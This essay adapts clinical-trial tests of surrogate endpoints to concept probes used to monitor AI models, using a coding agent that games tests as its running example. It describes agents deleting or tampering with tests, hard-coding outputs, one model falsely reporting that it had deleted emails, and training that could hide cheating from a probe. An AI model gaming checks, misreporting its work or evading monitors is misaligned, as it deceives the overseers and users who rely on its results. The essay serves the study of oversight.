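# Human-defined concepts as surrogates for model decisions: validation by the methods of clinical trials

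## Surrogate endpoints, concept scores and what an overseer wants to know

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they care about. Blood pressure is a standard example. A trial can show fairly quickly that a drug lowers it, but may take years to show that the drug prevents strokes. Statisticians have argued since the 1980s about when such a substitution is safe. People who oversee AI systems have begun to make a similar substitution. They read a number from inside a neural network, take it to show how strongly a human-named concept such as deception or cheating is present, and infer from it what the model will do. Medicine's tests for surrogates offer a way to check when that inference holds. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put a human-named concept through all of those tests, so much of the case for applying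 them to AI systems is extrapolated from medicine.

### The terms of a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to two or more groups, called arms. One arm gets the treatment, and another gets a placebo or the usual care. Because assignment is random, the arms differ at the outset only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the treatment.

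An endpoint is the variable that researchers compare between arms. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, its definition should be precise and typically include what assessors measure, when, and with which tool. The true endpoint, which regulators call a clinical endpoint, captures how a person feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint replaces that direct measure, and researchers trust it because they have evidence that it predicts clinical benefit. They use surrogates because many true endpoints are slow, rare or ethically difficult to observe, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from a US think tank.

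US regulators grade surrogates as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group reserves the top grade for surrogates with a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an *effect on* the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. If people with high blood pressure have more strokes, blood pressure is a correlate of stroke. To call it a surrogate, we also need to know that strokes fall when a treatment lowers it. Doctors learned this distinction from drugs that improved a correlate but didn't help patients, or killed them. Each grade also applies only to a particular use. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

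### Reading a concept from a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point *h* in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nobody chooses in advance what the dimensions stand for. Concept-based interpretability is the attempt to find human ideas in them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects inputs with and without some property, records the model's activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. For a new input with activations *h*, the probe computes a concept score, *w·h + b*, where *w* and *b* are the numbers it learned in training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in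 the activations, not that later layers use it.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear classifier's direction both to measure a concept and to check locally whether the network's output responds to it. A user defines "striped" with a set of striped pictures (30 can be enough) and a set of random ones. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards more stripes. Researchers then move the activations a tiny step along this vector and see whether the network's output for "zebra" goes up. The method assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two sets. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar) points out that a network can tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart without arranging its activations so that a flat boundary divides the striped animals from the plain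 ones.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which one part, *g*, is trained to predict named concepts from the input, and another part, *f*, computes the output from those predictions alone, so that the output is *f(g(x))*. For knee X-rays, *g* predicts ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, and *f* turns the ten numbers into an arthritis grade. A radiologist who sees that the bone spur prediction is wrong can correct it and see how the grade changes. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, with a typical error of 0.418 for the better versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Concept measurements can be much noisier when the network was not trained to predict the concepts. Linear probes fitted to the ordinary network predicted the clinical features with an error of 0.680, against about 0.53 in the bottleneck models.

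Sparse autoencoders reverse the order by finding features before anyone names them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, *h ≈ Dz*, where *D* contains the directions and almost all entries of *z* are zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest, so the name is a guess about what the feature represents.

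### A coding agent in trial terms

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tests and revises its work. When a test fails, the agent can fix the code or delete the test. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 runs in which the open model Qwen3-8B worked on programming problems. In many of these runs, the model was allowed to edit the test file. They trained classifiers to detect shortcuts from the model's activations as it wrote. Their set-up is close to the running example. The concept is "shortcut", meaning passing the checks without doing the task, and the decision is to submit work that games the tests.

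| | In a trial | For a neural network | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change (Z) | treatment | what someone does to the model or its input | a round of further training |
| Concept score (S) | surrogate endpoint | a number read from activations | the "shortcut" score while the agent works |
| Decision (T) | true endpoint | what the model does | submits work that games the tests, or does not |
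| Arm | patients with or without the treatment | runs with or without the change | new version, old version |
| Case | patient | one input or task | one programming task |

"Decision" here means the model's behaviour and does not imply deliberation. The correspondence with clinical trials is an analogy. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, draws much of this analogy for automatic evaluations of AI products, treating each product change as a trial, but does not deal with concepts inside a network.

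S can mispredict T in both directions. An agent that reads a user's warning against hard-coded answers may well have "shortcut" strongly present in its activations and still do the work honestly. Another agent may hard-code an answer in a way that was absent from the probe's training data, and so receive a low score.

The decision needs as careful a definition as any clinical endpoint. Jiang and colleagues compared two definitions. An attempt is a submission whose final files show tampered tests, hard-coded outputs, special-casing of the visible inputs or some other way around the evaluation. A successful exploit is an attempt that also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained to spot successful exploits ranked attempts with an AUC between 0.133 and 0.650, while monitors trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. AUC here is the chance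 that a random attempt scores higher than a random non-attempt on the same problem, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the running example, T therefore counts attempts whether or not they work, because an agent that deletes one test but fails another gives an overseer much the same reason to worry as one that succeeds.

What a concept score measures also depends on how it was trained. Jiang and colleagues used labels of the behaviour itself, which is sensible for detection, but the resulting score is a prediction of T, even though it is named after a concept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) built probes for three constructs, including "exploit reasoning", and followed them through training on a fixed set of tasks and candidate solutions. It explicitly did not aim to classify cheating responses. An overseer who reports that the shortcut concept is active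 is making a claim about a construct, which is a stronger claim than "this looks like past cheating".

Explainability research already uses the word "surrogate" for a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME, which the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes, fits an interpretable model to a black box's behaviour around a single prediction. Researchers judge the imitation by its fidelity, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures as the share of variance in the black box's outputs that the imitation reproduces on slightly altered inputs. But even a perfect imitation of today's coding agent gives no information about how the agent will behave after another month of training. In medicine, a surrogate is a measure whose purpose is to support inferences about the effect of a change.

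### Why an overseer wants a surrogate

A surrogate is hardly necessary in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, because shortcuts could be counted directly. The researchers had hidden tests, and an AI judge inspected most of the submissions. About a fifth of the training runs (26,329 of 133,009) contained a shortcut.

Observing T is harder in deployment. Suppose that an agent games the tests in 1 task out of 10,000 and an update doubles that rate. An overseer needs about 235,000 tasks in each arm to detect the doubling, by the usual sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), and somebody has to check each task properly because gamed work is designed to pass the tests. If the same update shifts the average concept score by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 1,600 tasks in each arm are enough to detect the shift. The overseer may also learn of the decision late, when a bug that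 a deleted test would have caught reaches a customer. For worse behaviour, such as sabotage, waiting to observe T means letting the harm happen.

These savings are worthwhile only if the shift in the score helps predict the shift in gaming. As in medicine, people most want to rely on a surrogate when the true outcome is rare, which is also when the surrogate is hardest to check.

### An alarm and an endpoint

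Overseers use concept scores as alarms and as endpoints. With an alarm, someone stops the agent or looks at its work when the score on a single task crosses a threshold. Google has added activation probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and probes that run on live traffic are well suited to this use. Alarms resemble diagnostic and monitoring biomarkers in medicine, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines separately from surrogate endpoints. A concept score is a surrogate in the clinical-trial sense only when the overseer uses it as an endpoint, by running two versions of a model on many tasks, comparing their scores, and releasing the version that scores better.

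An alarm that detects gaming well on single tasks can still be a bad endpoint for comparing versions of an agent. Suppose the old version games 2% of tasks, and the alarm catches every instance but also goes off on 3% of honest tasks, so it sounds on 4.9% of all tasks. The new version games 4% of tasks. The alarm again catches every instance, but false alarms have dropped to 0.5% of honest tasks, perhaps because the agent now writes tidier code, so it sounds on 4.5% of all tasks. The alarm has become more accurate on single tasks, but an overseer who prefers the version with fewer alarms would pick the one that cheats twice as often. Conversely, a score that barely separates gamed from honest work on any one task may still track differences between versions when averaged over thousands of tasks.

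Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used one score as both an alarm and an endpoint. They fine-tuned three small language models, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying a grader while defeating its purpose. They then trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features to tell the two versions apart. As an alarm, the score flagged a response when its average reached 0.5. Against GPT-4o's verdicts on the same responses, the alarm's F1 score (1 is perfect; both misses and false alarms lower it) was between 0.760 and 0.961 for all versions trained on any hacking examples. As an endpoint, the average score rose as the share of hacking examples in the training data increased from 5% to 90%, though it levelled off in one of the three model families.

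The rise is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the score can serve as a surrogate endpoint. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the labels recorded which version of the model wrote each response, not the behavior in it. Part of the rise may therefore show only that a model trained on more hacking data is more like the all-hacking version, which one would expect whatever the score measured. The changes also varied only the amount of the same data. An overseer will often want to judge a different kind of change, such as training meant to suppress the cheating.

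Schultzberg sorts the evidence for an automatic evaluation by what it compares. Standard validation checks that the evaluation agrees with human labels on single outputs, or that it ranks whole models as people would. Neither check establishes that effects on the evaluation predict effects on the real outcome across many changes, which is what a decision to release a change depends on. The same reasoning should apply to concept scores. A probe's accuracy on labelled cases helps show whether it can be used as an alarm, but leaves mostly open whether it can be used as an endpoint.

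### The overseer's argument

Someone who releases the new version of the coding agent because its "shortcut" score is lower relies on an argument of roughly this form:

- **P1:** The score measures the concept whose name it bears.
- **P2:** Across cases, the score predicts the decision.
- **P3:** When a change alters the decision, it does so through the concept.
- **P4:** The relation between score and decision that held for past changes will hold for the next one.
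- **Conclusion:** A change that lowers the score will make the decision rarer.

An alarm needs only P2, provided P2 stays true on new cases. It can use any regularity, so the concept's name is just a convenient label. The endpoint needs more than P2, and each premise can fail while the others appear to hold.

P1 fails when a score contains information beyond the concept it is named after, which the literature on concept models calls leakage. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a vector for the concept "CEO", and the three closest were pinstripes, apparently because the vector reflected what chief executives wear. A "shortcut" probe could similarly respond to any edit of a test file, including edits that honest programmers make. P2 is the most familiar premise and the easiest to check, at least where the decision occurs often enough to be counted.

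P3 is harder. The medical paper *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) explains that an AI model that predicts heart failure can stand in for heart failure in a trial only if it predicts well *and* the treatment works through a mechanism that the model captures. In the coding agent's case, suppose the probe relies partly on messy code. Training that teaches the agent to wrap its hard-coded answers in neat functions will then lower the score without reducing the cheating.

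A concept bottleneck model guarantees P3 for changes to the input, because the output depends on the input only through the concept scores. It doesn't guarantee P3 for further training, which can alter *f* so that the same scores lead to a different output. Leakage also weakens the guarantee, because if the "bone spur" score carries other information about the X-ray, an effect can pass through the score without passing through bone spurs. The architecture therefore makes P1 more important.

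The overseer may not need P3 at full strength. The statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 definition required a surrogate to capture the whole effect of a treatment. The Institute for Progress reports that this proved too rigid, and that the main approach today is to check whether effects on the surrogate reliably predict effects on the true outcome across many randomised trials. By analogy, an overseer with a long record of past changes might do without a complete account of the pathway. The overseer would then rely more on P4, which is least secure when the next change is unlike the earlier ones, for example when developers start training the agent against the probe itself. The premises need different kinds of evidence and are tested in turn in later sections, after a review of cases in which trusted medical surrogates failed.

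## How trusted surrogates failed in medicine

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These survivors are more likely than others to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it was natural to expect them to save lives. The case for using the beats as a surrogate was stronger than for many others, because they correlated with sudden death, were a plausible cause of it, and could be counted with a portable recorder.

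### Three failures

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. According to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), patients qualified if they had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature ventricular beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The researchers first gave drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether the beats would stop. They then randomised only the 1,727 patients (75%) in whom one of the three study drugs suppressed the beats, giving some that drug and others a placebo. This design ruled out the possibility that a bad result was due to the drugs failing to change the surrogate.

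After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Clinician (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths (43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo).

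Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these milder events gave no warning of the deaths. A doctor who watched the treated patients closely would have seen fewer irregular beats and no increase in these other problems. Some of the patients would have died, but some deaths are expected among heart attack survivors. The harm became visible only because the trial compared deaths in the treated group with deaths in a placebo group. The investigators still could not say how the drugs had killed people.

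*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning from CAST against using flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, was an even more trusted surrogate, and it failed in the case of torcetrapib. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, the "bad" kind, and one arm also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in that arm had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% from baseline, so the drug looked very successful when judged by cholesterol alone.

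The researchers planned to follow patients for 4.5 years but, according to NEJM Clinician, stopped after a median of 550 days because more patients were dying on torcetrapib. The hazard of death (the death rate among patients still alive) was 58% higher with torcetrapib than with atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the hazard of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher.

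Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which was an obvious possible cause of the harm. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients with a larger rise died less often than patients with a smaller one. This is hard to interpret because nobody randomised patients to a larger or smaller rise, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and the investigators could not exclude the possibility that blocking CETP was itself harmful. If aldosterone caused the harm, a drug that blocked CETP without raising aldosterone might still have helped, but if blocking CETP caused it, raising HDL in this way was a bad idea.

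Sodium fluoride, a treatment for osteoporosis, increased bone density without reducing fractures, even though women with thin bones break them more often. In a four-year trial, researchers randomised 202 postmenopausal women who already had vertebral fractures to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, and everyone took calcium. Density in the fluoride group rose by 35% in the lower spine and by 10 to 12% at the hip. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 in the placebo group.

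The trial was small, and only 135 of its 202 women finished it, but later evidence supports its findings. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised spinal density by 16.1% more than the control treatment, with no clear effect on vertebral fractures (relative risk 0.9, from 0.71 to 1.14) and a higher risk of other fractures (1.85, from 1.36 to 2.5). This is probably because the new bone was weaker. A scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but the risk of fracture also depends on how well the bone is built and where the mineral is. In the earlier trial, density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of compact outer bone.

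Bone density can predict fractures well for most treatments that raise it, yet fail to predict them for a treatment that raises it by making poor bone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nonetheless qualified it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013 and drew on decades of trials, the Institute for Progress reports.

### A surrogate that held up

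HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, at first raised a similar hope. *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) tested whether adding indinavir, one of the then-new protease inhibitors, to two older drugs would help people with advanced HIV. The 1,156 patients had at most 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. The trial was double-blind, and its primary endpoint was AIDS or death.

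Over a median of 38 weeks, 33 of 577 patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 63 of 579 on two. The hazard was half as high with three drugs. Eight patients died on three drugs and 18 on two. Viral load, measured in 190 randomly chosen patients, fell further with three drugs than with two. By week 40, CD4 counts had risen by a mean of 121 cells on three drugs and 40 on two.

A single trial in which the surrogate and the outcome agree is weak evidence that the surrogate is valid, because the treatment can improve each by a different route. The case for viral load was stronger because researchers had compared it with disease in many trials. *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint* (1999) found that a roughly threefold fall in viral load (about 0.5 log10) was associated with a lower risk of AIDS or death, and that larger and longer-lasting falls were associated with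 still lower risk. Most of these analyses pooled patients from different treatments, so they mainly show that patients whose viral load fell did better. This may be because healthier patients responded better to the drugs.

Comparisons between randomised arms help to close this gap. Across 16 trials of the older drugs, treatments with a greater effect on viral load also tended to have a greater effect on AIDS and death. But when the analysis included CD4 counts as well, only the difference in CD4 counts remained a significant predictor. Two treatments could also have similar effects on both markers but different effects on disease.

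Viral load also had a stronger biological basis as a surrogate because it directly measures HIV, the cause of AIDS, whereas HDL and extra heartbeats are further from the outcome or may be side effects of whatever produces it. Until 1997, the FDA required a drug to delay disease or death for full approval, according to Levin (1997), who reported from the agency's hearing that July on whether viral load could be used instead. The FDA later accepted viral load as a validated surrogate, which let companies seek full approval from the outset, according to BioCentury's *FDA HIV draft recommends seeking full approval*.

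CAST started with much weaker evidence. Doctors had data on patients with more and fewer irregular heartbeats, and data showing that drugs changed the number of beats, but no trial had shown whether suppressing the beats with drugs reduced the risk of death. An overseer with an accurate "shortcut" probe and a training method that lowers its score is in much the same position, because they don't know whether lowering the score improves the model's decisions.

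Even viral load has limits as a surrogate. In a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming considered it probably quite reliable when a treatment kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150. He thought using it to predict the long-term prospects of newly infected people was much more complicated, though this is where it would save the most time.

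### Where the causal path goes wrong

Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into causal diagrams in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). The diagrams all contain a disease, a surrogate, a true outcome and a treatment, but differ in the arrows between them. They help an overseer distinguish faults that look identical in a table of correlations. Applying them to the coding agent here is an inference from medicine, not an experimental finding about networks.

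In the simplest diagram the surrogate is off the causal path. The disease affects the surrogate and, separately, the outcome:

- disease → surrogate
- disease → outcome

Treating a surrogate does nothing for the outcome if the surrogate predicts the outcome but plays no part in causing it. Fleming's example is the transmission of HIV from mother to child. Mothers with higher CD4 counts are much less likely to infect their babies, so a doctor might give a mother interleukin-2 late in pregnancy to raise her count. According to Fleming, this has no effect on transmission. The count is a good sign of risk but is not part of how the virus reaches the child.

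For the coding agent, task difficulty could play the role of the disease. Hard tasks might produce the activity that a "shortcut" probe detects and also make the agent more likely to delete a failing test. The probe would then predict gaming quite well. But if a developer removed that activity by editing the activations, the probe's score would fall and the agent would keep deleting tests, because later layers never used the activity. This is the practical danger behind Barez and colleagues' warning that a network can contain information without using it.

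In the next diagram, the surrogate lies on one of several causal paths from the disease to the outcome, and the treatment affects only that path. The treatment may do some good, but less than expected from its effect on the surrogate. Fleming describes how this could happen with cholesterol. Suppose one drug lowers LDL and also improves HDL and other blood fats, while a new drug lowers LDL by the same amount and does little else. If investigators used the first drug to estimate how much a given fall in LDL improves outcomes, they will overestimate the second drug's benefit.

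An example with invented numbers shows the equivalent for a network. Suppose that an agent games 4% of its tasks. In 3% the "shortcut" concept is active, and in the other 1% the agent hard-codes an answer out of habit, without the concept being active. Past rounds of training reduced both kinds of gaming in proportion, so whenever high scores for the concept became half as common, gaming halved too. A new round of training halves only the first kind. High scores again become half as common, so the overseer expects gaming to fall to 2%. It falls only to 2.5%, a reduction a quarter smaller than expected, and further training of the same sort can never bring it below 1%.

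A treatment can also act by a route that the surrogate misses. Fleming and DeMets described one case in which that route is part of the disease process, so the surrogate may hide a real benefit. Fleming's example is chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder that leaves children open to serious infections. Researchers considered judging gamma-interferon only by whether it helped the children's cells kill bacteria, partly to avoid giving half of the children three placebo injections a week. They decided to count infections as well. The drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so they would have abandoned an effective treatment if they had relied on the surrogate.

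By analogy, training might teach the coding agent to compare the test files with the originals before it submits, and to restore any it has changed. Its "shortcut" score during the work could stay the same while the agent gamed the tests less often. An overseer who judged the change in training by that score would reject a real improvement. This error attracts less attention than a dangerous release, but it still does harm, especially if the rejected change was the safer one.

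In the other version, the treatment has an effect outside the disease process, usually called an off-target effect. Fleming places CAST here, and torcetrapib belongs here too if blood pressure or aldosterone explains the deaths. Fluoride fits less neatly, but it also produced new bone whose weakness the density scan did not detect.

Fleming gives an example of an off-target effect from the treatment of anaemia in patients with failing kidneys. The drug Epogen raises the haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells. Researchers compared a standard dose with a higher one. Within each arm, patients whose haematocrit was ten points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised the haematocrit by almost ten points on average, so deaths should have fallen by at least 25%. Instead they rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots. A strong correlation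 between haematocrit and survival had therefore suggested the wrong direction for the treatment's effect.

The same fault could arise with the coding agent. Suppose the new training from the earlier example also rewards the agent for never leaving a task unfinished. On some hard tasks where it used to admit failure, the agent now routinely writes the expected output into the code. The probe has never been exposed to this behavior and does not detect it. If this adds gaming on 2% of tasks, the total rises from 4% to 4.5%, even though high probe scores are half as common as before. A later section examines this reversal, called the surrogate paradox.

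Off-target effects are also the hardest to rule out. Fleming points out that researchers observe only the net effect of a treatment. If a diabetes drug reduces heart attacks by exactly the amount that its effect on blood sugar predicts, it may still have an extra benefit and an extra harm that cancel out, and the next drug may have only the harm. For the overseer, one successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the score captures everything that training does.

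### The record of accelerated approval

Regulators knew about these problems and still used surrogates, because patients were dying while trials ran. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The programme is a natural experiment in relying on plausible but unproved surrogates.

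Surrogates have a mixed record at best in cancer trials. According to the Institute for Progress, bevacizumab was approved for breast cancer based on progression-free survival and lost that approval after confirmatory studies found no effect on how long patients lived. Several analyses found that other cancer drugs approved on a surrogate typically stay on the market, and that insurers keep paying for them, even when later studies fail to show longer survival. Continued sale is therefore poor evidence that the surrogate was right, though a missing confirmation doesn't prove that a drug is useless. *From Survival to Significance*, the Duke Clinical Research Institute's record of an October 2025 meeting, notes that progression-free survival is widely used although its association with overall survival is often weak.

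Evidence is also thin for the surrogates regulators rely on outside cancer. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis linking a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients. Only 3 of the remaining 15 had consistently strong associations.

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had already found that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. None of the 11 members of the agency's advisory committee had recommended approval, and three resigned in protest. The drug has since left the market. The failure came more from setting aside evidence about the surrogate than from lacking it. An AI company with a finished model and a reassuring concept score would be similarly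 tempted to set aside evidence that the score is unreliable.

Defenders of surrogates make a good point when they reply that waiting for true endpoints also causes deaths. Trials of preventive treatments may need decades of follow-up, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, and many will never take place. Long trials also discourage investment in treatments for diseases that progress slowly. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that each year cut from the time needed to bring a cancer treatment to market raises research investment by 7 to 23%. Nobody seems to have a good count of the lives lost to delay, partly because it is impossible to identify the people who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed.

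In the indinavir trial, the difference in CD4 counts between the arms was already clear at week 4. By the end, 30 more patients on two drugs than on three had developed AIDS or died. Some of them might have been spared if the researchers had trusted the marker and offered everyone indinavir. In CAST, 37 more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, and trusting the surrogate would have exposed far more people to the same risk. Nobody could have told from the surrogates alone which one was safe to trust.

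Accelerated approval is a compromise between these risks, and it works better when the confirmatory trial is already under way at approval, since the drug then reaches full approval or withdrawal sooner. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to start counting gamed tasks before release, even if the count takes months to become informative, and to decide beforehand what result would lead to withdrawal. This is an extrapolation from drug regulation, and it suits only decisions whose worst outcome is reversible, such as releasing a model that might cheat on tests. If a model commits sabotage, withdrawing it may not undo the damage.

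### Networks are not patients

An overseer has a large advantage over the CAST investigators because a network's internals can be inspected and edited. A researcher can run the agent on a task, restore the same starting state, change only the activity that the probe reads, and run it again. Cardiologists couldn't return a patient to an earlier state, and they couldn't remove the extra beats without giving a drug that had many other effects. If gaming stays the same after the edit, the "shortcut" score is probably not on the causal path to gaming, and the researcher can find this out in an afternoon. An edit can also have off-target effects by disturbing other computations, but a researcher can easily repeat the experiment with many different edits, whereas CAST took years and led to patients' deaths.

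The disadvantage is that a model can be retrained in ways that no patient's body can. The basic workings of the body were settled by evolution long ago, which is one reason viral load could remain a useful surrogate from one generation of HIV drugs to the next. Training can change the connections between a concept and a decision. If developers also penalise the agent for a high "shortcut" score, training will favour any change to the network that lowers the score, including changes that leave the cheating intact but move it to where the probe can't detect it. Medicine has little experience with treatments that are optimised directly against the surrogate in this way. A drug company may favour compounds that raise HDL, but no similar process adjusts a patient's arteries to produce good cholesterol readings while they stay diseased.

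## Whether a concept score predicts the decision on the same case

Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats really did die more often than other survivors. That part of the reasoning behind CAST was sound. Its counterpart in the overseer's argument is P2: among the tasks that one version of the coding agent works on, those with a higher "shortcut" score end in gaming more often. In symbols, P(T = 1 | S = s) rises with s. Statisticians call the strength of this relation individual-level surrogacy. It can hold whatever goes on inside the network, so it differs from three claims that people often make on the same evidence:

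- A researcher can decode the concept: a classifier can tell from the activations whether it is present.
- The model uses the concept: later layers would compute something different without it.
- The decision follows the concept: a stronger "shortcut" concept makes gaming more likely.

The agent in the earlier example, which heeds a user's warning against hard-coded answers, may well use the "shortcut" concept to recognise what to avoid. If many users write such warnings, high scores will be associated with honest work, and P2 will fail even though the concept is decodable and the agent uses it.

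### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers fit the *w* and *b* in a probe's score, *w·h + b*, to labelled cases, usually by logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability. They have to choose a layer and combine the scores of hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) into one score per case. Jiang and colleagues ran several probes on the agent's activations as it wrote. The best one scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so a short stretch of suspicious code is enough to raise the case's score.

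The researcher then tests the probe on new cases. Jiang and colleagues used 315 programming problems that were not in the training data. For their main measure, they compared shortcuts with honest attempts at the same problem, so that a probe could not do well just by recognising problems on which the agent is likely to cheat.

Most studies report AUROC (called AUC above), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. But an alarm uses only one threshold, and its usefulness depends on its recall (the share of positive cases that set it off) and false-alarm rate (the share of negative cases that do) at that threshold.

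A probe can have a high AUROC and still have poor recall at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, with obstacles such as a corrupted file or a limit on queries. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted none of the emails it was supposed to delete, and reported that it had deleted them all. A probe for such false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. The sample is small, but the low recall at the strictest threshold is a reason not to choose an alarm by its AUROC.

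### Decoding without use

A flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself, whatever the network represents. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. As Barez and colleagues describe the method, the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. If a probe is right 95% of the time on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents.

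Selectivity is a check on decoding only. To test use, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information and measured what happened to the model's behaviour, a method they called amnesic probing. It deletes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction *w*:

*h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w*

With *w* = (1, 0) and *h* = (3, 4), for example, *h′* is (0, 4), and the probe now gives every case the same score. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher fits a new probe to what remains, deletes its direction too, and repeats. The model then continues from the altered activations. If it does its task much worse, it was probably using the information, though an imprecise deletion can also damage other concepts. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using the information, because it can use a redundant copy instead. These edits come up again in the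 later section on how much of an effect passes through the concept.

Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

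The paper distinguishes four failures behind such results. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the coding agent and are an extrapolation.

| Failure | What goes wrong | A "shortcut" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or nobody corrected for many comparisons | a probe trained on other tasks ranks the same runs differently |
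| Misspecification | even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | no flat boundary separates shortcuts from honest work |
| Non-identifiability | incompatible explanations fit equally well | "takes a shortcut" and "edits a test file" fit the same labels |
| Mismatch | the measured quantity is not the one in the claim | an overseer cites accurate decoding as proof of use |

More data reduces estimation error but does not fix the mismatch, which matters most here. To address the mismatch, the paper compares the trained network with *B* randomised copies of it. If *k* of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1), so with 100 copies it can be as low as 0.0099.

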